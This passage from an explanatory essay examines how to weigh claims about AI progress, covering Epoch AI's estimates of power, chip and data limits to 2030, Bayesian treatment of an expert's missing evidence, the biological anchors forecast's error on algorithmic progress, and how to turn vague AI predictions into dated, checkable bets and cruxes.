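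To estimate the supply, Epoch AI projected that American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. It guessed that the largest company would have a third of this and could devote 80% of its share to a single run, or 8 gigawatts. That is only slightly more than 6, and it depends on a small difference between two large numbers. If data centres reached only 80 gigawatts, AI would get 20, and the largest run about 5.

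Epoch AI also considered ways around a power shortage, such as spreading training over several sites or paying for new gas plants, which take under two years to build. Even if developers had to fund all their own power stations, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips. But a transmission line takes around ten years and a grid connection about five, so spending more might not solve the problem by 2030.

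**Chips.** A run on this scale would take nearly 20 million H100s or their equivalent. The obstacles were the packaging that joins processors to memory and the high-bandwidth memory itself. Silicon was not an obstacle, since H100 production was using only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Based on suppliers' plans, Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

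**Data.** The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web had about 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. Developers usually increase model size in proportion to data, so using 30 times the data would mean a model 30 times larger and about 900 times the compute. The resulting training run would use 8 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half of what the trend required, so web text would have run out before 2030. Epoch AI's estimate exceeded the target only because it included images, video and audio. Its range for data is so wide because nobody knew how much those would help.

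Latency is a delay that buying more chips doesn't remove. Training updates a model after each batch of data, and each update has to finish before the next begins. Larger batches mean fewer updates, but beyond a certain size they stop helping much. Epoch AI checked an extreme case in which an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre connects data centres across the United States. Signals would need 110 milliseconds per update, allowing about 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a training run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, some 300 times the target.

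The study assessed technical feasibility. It did not predict that investors would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for such a run, or that the resulting model would be AGI. An optimist who cites it for either claim is adding their own premise.

### How those estimates compare with later figures

Chip supply has grown about as fast as the study forecast. The forecast was that the number of chips would grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's datacenter chips have become about 1.6 times faster each year, so the forecast implies that computing power would grow 2.1- to 3.2-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The study had projected 1.5 to 2 million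 H100s for all of 2024.

If chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year while training runs grow fourfold, the largest run's share of new chips must grow 1.6-fold each year, unless runs also become longer or use less precise arithmetic. If that share could rise tenfold before other uses of chips prevented further increases, the formula for when a limit binds gives about five years.

Estimates of the power needed have risen. In a later white paper with EPRI, an American electricity research institute, Epoch AI expected the largest runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The 8 gigawatts that one company could obtain, according to the 2024 study, would cover only the lower part of that range. The white paper put existing American capacity for AI at about 5 gigawatts, compared with 3 in North America at the end of 2023, so most of the 30 gigawatts still had to be built. Another Epoch AI projection, reported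 in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, is that the leading supercomputer in June 2030 will use 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless reaches the same conclusion, that the trends could feasibly continue to the end of the decade. It lists investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. Nearly all these figures come from one institute, so they are not fully independent of one another.

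Construction times may now be the sceptic's best argument for a slowdown before 2030. A very large data centre usually takes one to three years to build, and sometimes longer, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Meta's Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Developers will therefore have to start many of the sites for a 2030 training run well before they know whether the models of 2028 justify the expense.

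## Weighing an expert's word when part of the argument is missing

Engineers sometimes leave gaps in a bottleneck argument that they could fill but the listener cannot. Suppose an engineer says that memory bandwidth will stop the best AI models from growing any further before 2030. The listener asks how much bandwidth those models will need and how much the chips of 2030 will have. The engineer replies that anyone who has worked on this knows the answer. The listener still has to decide what to believe with only the engineer's word to go on.

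### Why the number may be missing

The engineer may know something that is hard to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found a good deal of it among British physics groups trying to build a new type of gas laser. The design was in the journals, but Collins met nobody who had got a laser working from published sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

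*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how missing knowledge held up a field. Russian physicists had measured how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses its energy, and for about 20 years Western laboratories could not reproduce the result. A group in Glasgow succeeded after working alongside one of the Russians. The Russians had been right, but nobody could have confirmed it from their papers.

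These experts could at least point to a working laser or a crystal that kept vibrating. An engineer whose tacit knowledge is that something *can't* be done has nothing similar to show, but can still predict particular failures. If they can look at five designs that nobody has run yet and correctly say which two will stall waiting for memory, they have real knowledge, even if they can't explain how they know.

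Confidentiality is a different problem, because the engineer could state the number but isn't allowed to. Chip designers know about unreleased products, and researchers at AI labs know about unreleased models. They can usually say what kind of information they are withholding and who could confirm it. They may also be able to show it to someone who has signed the same confidentiality agreement.

Sometimes the engineer doesn't have time to give a proper answer, which might take a week of unpaid work. But naming a paper or giving a figure to the nearest factor of ten takes a minute, so lack of time doesn't explain why someone gives nothing at all.

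The engineer may also have no number. They may have picked up the conclusion from colleagues, or noticed that memory is a nuisance today without working out when it would become a barrier. A good test is to ask what the number would have to be for them to change their mind. Someone who has done the calculation can normally answer at once, even if the data are secret, because a threshold reveals nothing about the data. Someone who hasn't will often repeat the conclusion or bring up another obstacle. The question is unfair to people with tacit knowledge, who may do much better if the listener gives them concrete cases to judge.

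### What silence is worth

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published separate papers showing when silence should count against a speaker. Grossman wrote about sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers.

Suppose the strength of a speaker's evidence is a whole number from 1 to 10, with every value equally likely. The speaker can show the evidence or keep quiet, but can't fake it. If listeners assumed that silent speakers had average evidence, they would assign them 5.5, and every speaker with a 6 or higher would do better by showing their evidence. Listeners would then infer that silent speakers had between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so speakers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. The average for silent speakers would fall to 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs, and then those with a 2. In the end only speakers with a 1 would keep quiet,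 and listeners would be right to assume that a silent speaker has the weakest possible evidence.

The argument assumes that the speaker has the evidence, that the listener knows this and can verify the evidence once it is shown, and that the speaker loses nothing by showing it. It also assumes that the speaker wants the listener to be as convinced as possible and that both sides follow the reasoning to the end. A software company that advertises its product as the fastest on the market but won't publish a speed test comes close to meeting all of these conditions. An engineer who makes a remark on a podcast and then goes back to work may meet none of them.

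Even a moderate penalty for showing evidence changes the result a good deal. If speakers lose slightly more than two points on the same scale by showing their evidence, the process stops early. Speakers with 6 or more show it and the rest keep quiet, so silence is worth 3 instead of 1. Silence still counts against the speaker, but it no longer implies that the speaker has nothing.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested whether people reason this way, using a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts, but disclosure was less complete than it predicts. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act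 were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. A column on VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

Listeners in disputes about AI get almost no such feedback, so they may well make the same mistake and give too much credit to speakers who leave out a figure they could easily have given. The opposite mistake is to treat an engineer's failure to answer a 5,000-word critique as an admission of error, even though a full reply would take a lot of work.

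### Putting numbers on the engineer's word

The listener can combine these considerations using Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that the claim is true and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Before hearing from the engineer, the listener puts the odds that the memory bottleneck will hold at 1:3, a probability of 25%. The listener estimates that engineers with this background would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. (The questions in "How far the speaker's experience reaches" help with this estimate.) The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the engineer's assertion raises the odds to 1:1, or 50%.

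The listener then asks for the key number and doesn't get it. Suppose a busy engineer would fail to give one 40% of the time if the bottleneck were real, and 80% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the odds drop to 1:2.

Suppose the engineer does give the number and it checks out. If a number this bad for AI has a 90% chance of turning up when the bottleneck will hold and a 10% chance when it won't, the ratio is 9. Multiplying the original odds of 1:3 by 9 gives odds of 3:1 that the bottleneck will hold.

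| What the listener has learned | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1:3 | 25% |
| The engineer's assertion | 1/3 × 3 | 1:1 | 50% |
| The assertion, then no number | 1/3 × 3 × 0.5 | 1:2 | 33% |
| A number that checks out | 1/3 × 9 | 3:1 | 75% |
| The same number, with the assertion counted again | 1/3 × 9 × 3 | 9:1 | 90% |

The last row is a mistake. The engineer's assertion was evidence because it suggested that a number like this existed. Once the listener has the number, multiplying by 3 again counts the same evidence twice. People easily make this mistake when they say that a calculation is sound and add that a leading engineer made it.

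After the engineer fails to give the number, the listener is still slightly more convinced than before the conversation, at 33% instead of 25%. That result depends on how hard the number was to supply. If it was public and took a few minutes to find, the engineer might fail to give it only 10% of the time if the bottleneck were real, compared with 80% if it weren't. The odds would then fall from 1:1 to 1:8, well below the 1:3 the listener started with. If a confidentiality agreement covers the number, the engineer might withhold it about 90% of the time if the bottleneck were real and perhaps 95% if it weren't, so the silence would barely change the odds. It is therefore worth finding out why the number is missing before deciding how much its absence should change the odds.

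### When a source reports evidence

The engineer might also give a number that the listener can't check. Textbooks on reasoning traditionally treat an argument's content and its source separately, and many classify appeals to authority as a fallacy. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues argue that a listener should combine the two using probability theory.

Let h be the chance that a source reports a piece of evidence when it exists, and f the chance that the source reports it when it doesn't. If a and b are the chances that the evidence exists when the claim is true and when it is false, the likelihood ratio of the report is

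ratio = (a(h − f) + f) / (b(h − f) + f)

In the example, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, which gave a ratio of 9 when the listener could check. Suppose the engineer would quote the number 95% of the time if it were correct, and 20% of the time if it weren't, perhaps from a faulty memory or an old slide. The ratio for the report is then 0.875/0.275, or about 3.2, so the unchecked number is about as strong as the bare assertion was. Its ratio can never exceed h/f, which is 4.75 here, even if the evidence would be conclusive for anyone who saw it.

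Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested whether people weigh arguments roughly this way. Participants read short dialogues in which someone argued that a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one or fifty experiments that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Participants found the argument more convincing when there were more experiments and when the source was better. The number of experiments also made a bigger difference when the source was good, as the formula predicts.

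Participants did not treat the argument as only as strong as its weakest link, and they were right not to. By the weakest-link rule, if a listener distrusted the email more than either set of experiments, fifty experiments would be no more convincing than one.

What a source says also affects how reliable it seems. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how people use a message to judge its source's reliability. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, and thinks the speaker is equally likely to be always right or guessing at random. If the speaker then asserts the claim, the listener's probability for it should rise to 25%, and the probability that the speaker is always right should fall from 50% to 17%.

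Both changes are reasonable, but they can keep a group whose members already agree from correcting a mistake. If the members are confident that AGI is near, each engineer who doubts it will look a little less competent to them, and the tenth will sway them less than the first. Engineers who think AGI is nonsense discount its proponents in the same way. A listener can reduce this effect by first judging speakers on statements that can be checked separately from the disputed claim, such as a chip's measured bandwidth.

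### When a checked argument replaces authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained why an expert's assertion carries little or no weight once the argument behind it is known. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener would reasonably believe the geologist and not the teenager. But if both then presented equally good technical cases, with references that checked out, the geologist would have at most a minor advantage. If two people had equal credentials but one gave a good argument and the other a bad one, the first would keep a large advantage.

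The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments persuade experts. An expert's belief is evidence for the claim only through those arguments, so someone who already has them learns nothing more from the belief. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night should not change that estimate.

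An argument can replace the engineer's reputation as evidence only if the listener understands the argument and has all of it. To a listener who can't follow the calculation, a wrong one looks as good as a right one, so seeing it has a likelihood ratio of about 1. That listener still has to rely on the engineer's reputation.

Speakers also rarely state everything that convinced them. An engineer may quote one number but believe it partly because of a dozen failed projects they didn't mention. Yudkowsky accepts that an expert's authority always carries some weight, because good experts are more likely to know about counter-evidence and because judging a single step of an argument can take decades of practice. If he and the physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability, he would trust it slightly more coming from Jaynes, though he also found a small error in one of Jaynes's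 books.

In the worked example, the engineer's remaining authority might justify a ratio of 1.3, which would raise the odds from 3:1 to 3.9:1, or from 75% to about 80%. To justify the full ratio of 3, the engineer would need grounds for the claim that don't depend on the number and are as strong as the original assertion suggested.

Several experts can cause the same double counting. Ten engineers with a ratio of 3 each would turn odds of 1:3 into nearly 20,000:1 if their judgements were independent. If they are all repeating one forecast, like the followers of Goldman's guru, the first engineer moves the odds to 1:1 and the other nine add nothing. If each of those nine had also checked the forecast a little, for a ratio of 1.2 each, the odds would be about 5:1. A listener who reads the forecast itself no longer needs to count the engineers, only to ask what each of them knows that isn't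 in it.

### Long arguments have gaps too

A critic who answers the engineer with 10,000 words of explicit reasoning has shown more of the argument, but the listener still has to ask what is missing, because only some of the people who could have written such a piece did. The forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) explains why this selection made him uneasy in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He was writing about the danger from AI rather than whether it can be built, but his points apply to both.

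He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a great deal of time looking for arguments that AGI would be dangerous, and that no community had spent as much time looking for counterarguments. People who find the idea absurd usually move on to something else instead of refuting it, so the arguments on one side become more polished, whichever side is right. Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, which has many more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so the defenders usually already have an answer to a newcomer's objection. They added that evolution has the same advantage over creationism, so the imbalance doesn't show that the better-defended view is false.

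The number of arguments is therefore poor evidence. If 50 people spend years looking for reasons to believe something, they will probably find ten plausible ones whether it is true or not, so the likelihood ratio for "there are ten good arguments" is close to 1. But this selection doesn't make any single argument invalid. If the listener checks one and it holds, it counts for as much as it would have coming from someone who wasn't looking for reasons to believe the claim.

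In a comment below the post *Disciplined iconoclasm*, Bouchard (2025) complained that only "weird masochists" would spend their time arguing about AGI with members of effective altruism forums, and that many members had never heard the case against language models leading to AGI. Another commenter replied that the forums often discussed this case, and gave examples. Bouchard accepted that one example was a real discussion but found its arguments hand-wavy. Bouchard wanted AI researchers who disagree to write out their reasons in academic papers. Until more of them do, their absence from the forums mostly reflects the time and effort it takes to argue there.

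Sempere's other main worry was long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. His example was the standard argument for a land value tax, which says that land is in fixed supply, so taxing it can't discourage anyone from producing it, and the tax therefore wastes nothing. Every step seems sound, but somebody has to measure what the land is worth without the buildings, and that may introduce waste. A flaw like this is hard to see because it lies in the meaning of a word.

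Arguments about AI contain many such words. Someone may argue that AI can now do research, that research improves AI, and that AI will therefore improve itself. "Research" may mean running an experiment someone else designed in the first step, but include deciding which experiments are worth running in the second. This problem is separate from the arithmetic of many-step arguments in "What each side claims", because each step can be nearly certain given its own meaning of "research".

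Sempere also distinguished the probability a model gives from the probability a person should hold after allowing for the model being wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% and has a 70% chance of being roughly right, and the listener would otherwise say 30%. The listener's overall probability should then be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30%, or 72%. The same correction applies to a sceptic's model that gives 5%.

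These doubts can go too far, because someone who attributes every good argument to selection can never learn from one. Sempere admitted that he might be in this position. He was also reacting to views he had met between 2016 and 2019, and he said that perhaps nobody still held them. It is safer to treat selection as a reason to look for the missing arguments than to discount the ones on the page by a fixed amount.

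### How the biological anchors forecast went wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at Open Philanthropy, was among the most explicit forecasts of AGI made up to that time. It was long and technical, it stated its assumptions, and readers could change the numbers themselves. *Biological Anchors*, an early account of the report by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does, and then how much it would take to train a neural network that did as much. She adjusted this for better algorithms and worked out when somebody would be able to afford it.

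Nobody knew how much computation AGI would need, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. One of the highest was 10^45 FLOP, an estimate of all the computation done by animal brains during evolution, most of it by tiny worms called nematodes. The resulting forecast centred on the 2050s.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reviewed the Bio Anchors report and thought its central ideas had held up remarkably well. Progress had come mainly from more computation, and Cotra had been close on how fast spending would grow and computation would get cheaper. The strange anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest cancelled out. But he no longer found AGI in the 2050s plausible, and he traced most of the error to one number.

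That number was the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra's figure was about 30% a year. The real figure was about 200%, according to Epoch AI data that John Crox had used in 2025 to grade a later version of the model. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. The last row of the table uses the growth rates to calculate how long effective compute would take to increase by a factor of 10^12, roughly the increase that Alexander says the forecast had to cover.

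| | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | 22 | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone reduces the 22 years to 13. A tenfold error in how much computation AGI needs would shift Cotra's date by less than two years. Much of the public argument was about nematodes and brains, where even a large error would have made little difference.

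Cotra took her figure mainly from one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress, because nobody could directly optimise for a system that didn't exist yet. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Later research found that the rate of progress differs by as much as a factor of ten between tasks, and that it is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

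Cotra wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and said she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this in a critique, as a secondary example of how much a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. He also pointed out that Cotra had used fixed values instead of ranges for important quantities, which made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

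Some critics suspected that Cotra had settled on a respectable conclusion first and then chosen numbers to fit it. This is hard to rule out, since any model with several uncertain inputs makes this possible. But there was hardly any other research on algorithmic progress in 2020, and even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure would have shortened the 22 years only to 18.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method at the time. He expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but that no such change has happened. Others reply that it came in 2024, when developers found that models did much better if they could compute for longer before answering. They disagree partly about how big a change has to be to count.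 No one can finally score the forecast until people agree on whether AGI has arrived, so its clearest error is in the growth rate rather than the date.

The explicit argument had a large advantage over an engineer's hunch, because readers could find the weak number in 2020 and correct it in 2025 while keeping the rest. But a listener impressed by the amount of detail would have trusted the wrong part of it. Finding a weak number also doesn't show which way correcting it will move the answer. Alexander complains that many critics treated the uncertainty as a reason to relax about AI, when the error turned out to be in the other direction.

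### Claims from inside the laboratories

AI companies ask for the same kind of trust as the engineer when they say AI is advancing fast and cite work that outsiders can't see. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had achieved an "automated research intern" by its own measurements. It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities".

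The definition makes the claim much narrower than the headline. It also gives outsiders a specific claim to dispute, which a bare statement that AI was transforming research would not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that on tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful attempts. That figure doesn't show how many attempts failed, or how much of a person's time each intervention took, since a one-line hint and a rewritten experiment would both count.

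A company has more to gain from such an announcement than an engineer on a podcast does, and it can choose both the milestone and how to measure it. Suppose OpenAI would have made the announcement 90% of the time if the system met the definition, and 45% of the time if the measurements were too generous. That ratio of 2 would raise a listener's odds from 1:3 (25%) to 2:3 (40%). Outsiders can't simply rerun the test, because the tasks come from the company's own unreleased research.

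Anthropic published its own figure that month in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Its R&D Automation Index puts the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to produce the ratings.

The disclosure helps readers see where the measurement might go wrong. If the models overestimate Claude's contribution by the same proportion every month, the level is too high but the trend is right. The trend is also wrong if newer models overestimate it more than older ones do. The company could have staff rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' answers, then publish how often the two sets of ratings agreed. This would reveal none of the research, so confidentiality would be a poor excuse for refusing,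 and a refusal should count against the company.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much human time Claude saves, because work that Claude leads under supervision can still take human time. Even if 26% were a share of time, and the work Claude leads took no time at all, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. Staff might feel the gain was far larger, but the developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI had helped them.

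Kirgis and colleagues provided an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

OpenAI's claim was about well-defined tasks under human direction, while these agents had an open-ended question and had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. The two rejections are therefore only weak evidence against the "intern", and the completed engineering is slight evidence for it.

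The rejections are much stronger evidence against the claim that AI can carry out research on its own. Agents that produced acceptable results 80% of the time would fail twice in a row only 4% of the time, compared with 64% for agents that succeeded 20% of the time. The ratio is 1/16, which would turn even odds into 1:16. The true ratio is closer to 1, because both cases used the same model and the same kind of set-up, so the two failures may share a cause. The experiment also came before the September announcements and tested earlier models. Repeating it with newer models and a few dozen papers would be far better evidence of how well AI does research than another percentage from inside a company.

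## Turning the claim into a test with a date

An engineer who can't yet show their reasons can still predict what will happen if they are right. If both sides write that prediction down in advance and agree on how to check it, a listener who can't follow the technical argument can wait for the result. Most claims about AI need a good deal of rewriting before they can be tested this way.

### The parts of a checkable claim

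In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would probably exist around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a scientist and AI sceptic, disputed this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stakes of a bet to $10 million. The date has passed, but people can still argue about who was right because Musk didn't say which abilities counted or how to compare an AI with a person.

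A checkable claim includes a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source for settling it. It is more useful if it also includes a probability and the conditions that would void it.

A forecast by Richard Ren has nearly all of these parts. He gave a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027, AI agents would be able to do software tasks that take people at least eight hours, with a success rate of 50% or more. METR or other public evaluations would settle it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already almost 12 hours by March 2026, so the forecast came true a year early. Its weakness was that it didn't specify whose figure would count if METR reported seven hours and another evaluator reported nine.

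Conditions cover events that would settle a claim for the wrong reason. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt and Marcus used company revenues to decide the outcome. One criterion was whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. (It was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune.) One bettor put the chance of a crash at about 25%. The other put it at about 4%, most of which came from the possibility that one of the companies would collapse through fraud or internal turmoil. A clause cancelling the bet in that case would have made it a better test of their disagreement.

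Probabilities show how far a forecaster has changed their mind. In 2020 the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and gave it a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070. In 2024 he kept the definition and the last two dates but moved the 10% date from 2035 to 2028. The change shows that he had come to take early AGI more seriously without changing his middle estimate, a detail that "I now have shorter timelines" would have left out.

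### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose an engineer says that memory will stop AI from getting any bigger, and a critic disagrees. The table shows how they might rewrite the claim until they agree on what would settle it.

| Version of the claim | What they could still argue about |
|---|---|
| Memory will stop AI from getting any bigger | Bigger in what sense? |
| The compute used in the largest training run will stop growing | Does slow growth count as stopping? |
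| It will grow less than fourfold in two years | Which two years? |
| It will grow less than fourfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028 | Whose estimate counts? |
| The same, by Epoch AI's central estimates on 30 June 2029 | What if Epoch AI stops publishing, or a government limits training runs? |
| The same, but void in either of those cases | How sure is the engineer? |
| The same, with a probability of 80% | Nothing about how it resolves |

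The threshold has to separate the two views. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would grow 16-fold in two years, while the engineer expects almost no growth. A threshold of fourfold growth over the two years is about halfway between these predictions in multiplicative terms. A 15-fold threshold would let the engineer win after a small slowdown, and a 1.1-fold threshold would let the critic win even if growth had nearly stopped. The six-month delay gives Epoch AI time to collect information about the last runs of 2028.

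Before they agree on the claim, both sides should try resolving it on some awkward hypothetical results. If Epoch AI's range for the increase runs from threefold to sixfold, the phrase "central estimates" determines which number to use. Both sides also need to decide whether a model trained in several stages over a year counts as one run, which is much easier to settle before either side knows the outcome.

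The final version still doesn't test the engineer's claim that memory limits will be the reason training runs stop growing. They might stop growing because investors lost interest, and the engineer would win the test without being right about memory, so a second measurement is needed to test the cause.

### Getting early tests out of "never"

When somebody says a bottleneck will never go away, a listener can ask what the claim rules out in the next year or two. If memory limits training, faster processors should spend more of their time waiting for data, so their utilisation, the share of peak speed they reach, should fall. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At the growth rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's chips, the speed of 32-bit arithmetic grows by a factor of about 2.3 in two years, and memory bandwidth by a factor of about 1.5. If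 memory was already the limit and nobody found a way to move less data, utilisation would drop from 40% to about 26%.

The engineer could therefore predict that no developer will report more than 30% for a frontier training run on the chips available two years from now. If developers still report 40%, either memory was not the limit or they found a way around it, and either would weaken the claim. A fall to 26% would support the engineer's view of the next few years, but it would be much weaker evidence for "never", since a solution could still come later.

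An engineer may reply that the bottleneck won't prevent anything before 2035. This is a legitimate answer, but it makes the claim a long-range forecast, and everyday experience with chips does little to support forecasts of that kind.

A sceptic can also get early tests by dating the first few steps of the reversed premortem in "How far the speaker's experience reaches". Irpan did something similar in 2020 when he assumed AGI would come soon and described how it might happen. In his story, somebody built a useful app on a large language model, its revenue paid for more hardware and larger models, and research concentrated on methods that improved with scale. He considered this unlikely, but by 2024 he thought all of it had happened, and this was one reason he took an early date for AGI more seriously. He could check each step within four years, although the steps did not show that AGI would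 follow.

### Finding the crux

A clear test can fail to settle a disagreement if both sides expect the same result. A crux is a question whose answer would change what people think about the main claim. You can find one by asking each side how likely they think each possible answer is and what they would believe about the claim after learning the answer.

Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance and an optimist gives it 70%. They consider whether, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will keep a small company's accounts for three months without a serious error.

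| | Sceptic | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040, as of today | 10% | 70% | 60 points |
| The agent passes the test | 20% | 80% | |
| AGI by 2040, if it passes | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| AGI by 2040, if it fails | 5% | 30% | 25 points |

This is a good crux because either result would narrow the disagreement. A pass would greatly raise the sceptic's estimate that AI can be built, and a failure would greatly lower the optimist's. "Will chips get cheaper?" would be a useless crux if both sides were already 95% sure of the answer.

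A person's present confidence should equal the average of their possible confidence levels after the test, weighted by how likely each result is. The sceptic gives a pass a 20% chance, and would be 30% confident after a pass and 5% confident after a failure, so they should be 10% confident now (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%). An optimist who says a pass would raise their confidence but a failure wouldn't change it has made a mistake. Either they should already be more confident, or a failure should lower their confidence.

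People who write down numbers sometimes find that they disagree less than they thought, or about something else. In a LessWrong discussion of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, a commenter wanted to bet against the article's author but could not tell what exactly the author was predicting. The commenter therefore made a forecast first, giving a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform about ten times as many operations per joule of energy by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain. The author had argued that there was plenty of room for progress, but replied that, leaving chip architecture aside, this forecast was more optimistic than their own. They turned out to disagree about whether energy already limits what designers can do with more transistors.

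The forecast has a quantity, two thresholds, a date and two probabilities, but it has no source and does not define an operation. Nvidia's leading chip at the time was the A100, rated at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 400 watts. The B200, announced in 2024, is rated at 2,250 trillion at 1,000 watts, so operations per joule rose 2.9-fold. The B200 can also do 9,000 trillion operations per second on less precise 4-bit numbers, which makes the gain 11.5-fold if those operations count. The commenter expected much of the improvement to come from low-precision arithmetic, which suggests that they should. But the commenter also gave the A100's power as 250 watts, which is correct for another version of the chip and reduces the gain to 7.2-fold. None of these gains reaches a hundredfold, but the tenfold forecast may already have come true, depending on which operations count and which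 version of the A100 is the baseline, neither of which the forecast specifies.

### When opponents looked for cruxes together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change each side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes one from April and May 2023. Its 22 participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

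*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in which sceptical and concerned participants looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, summarised the opponent's view and proposed questions that would mostly resolve by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. For each question, the participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be after a "yes". They spent about ten minutes on each question, and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones.

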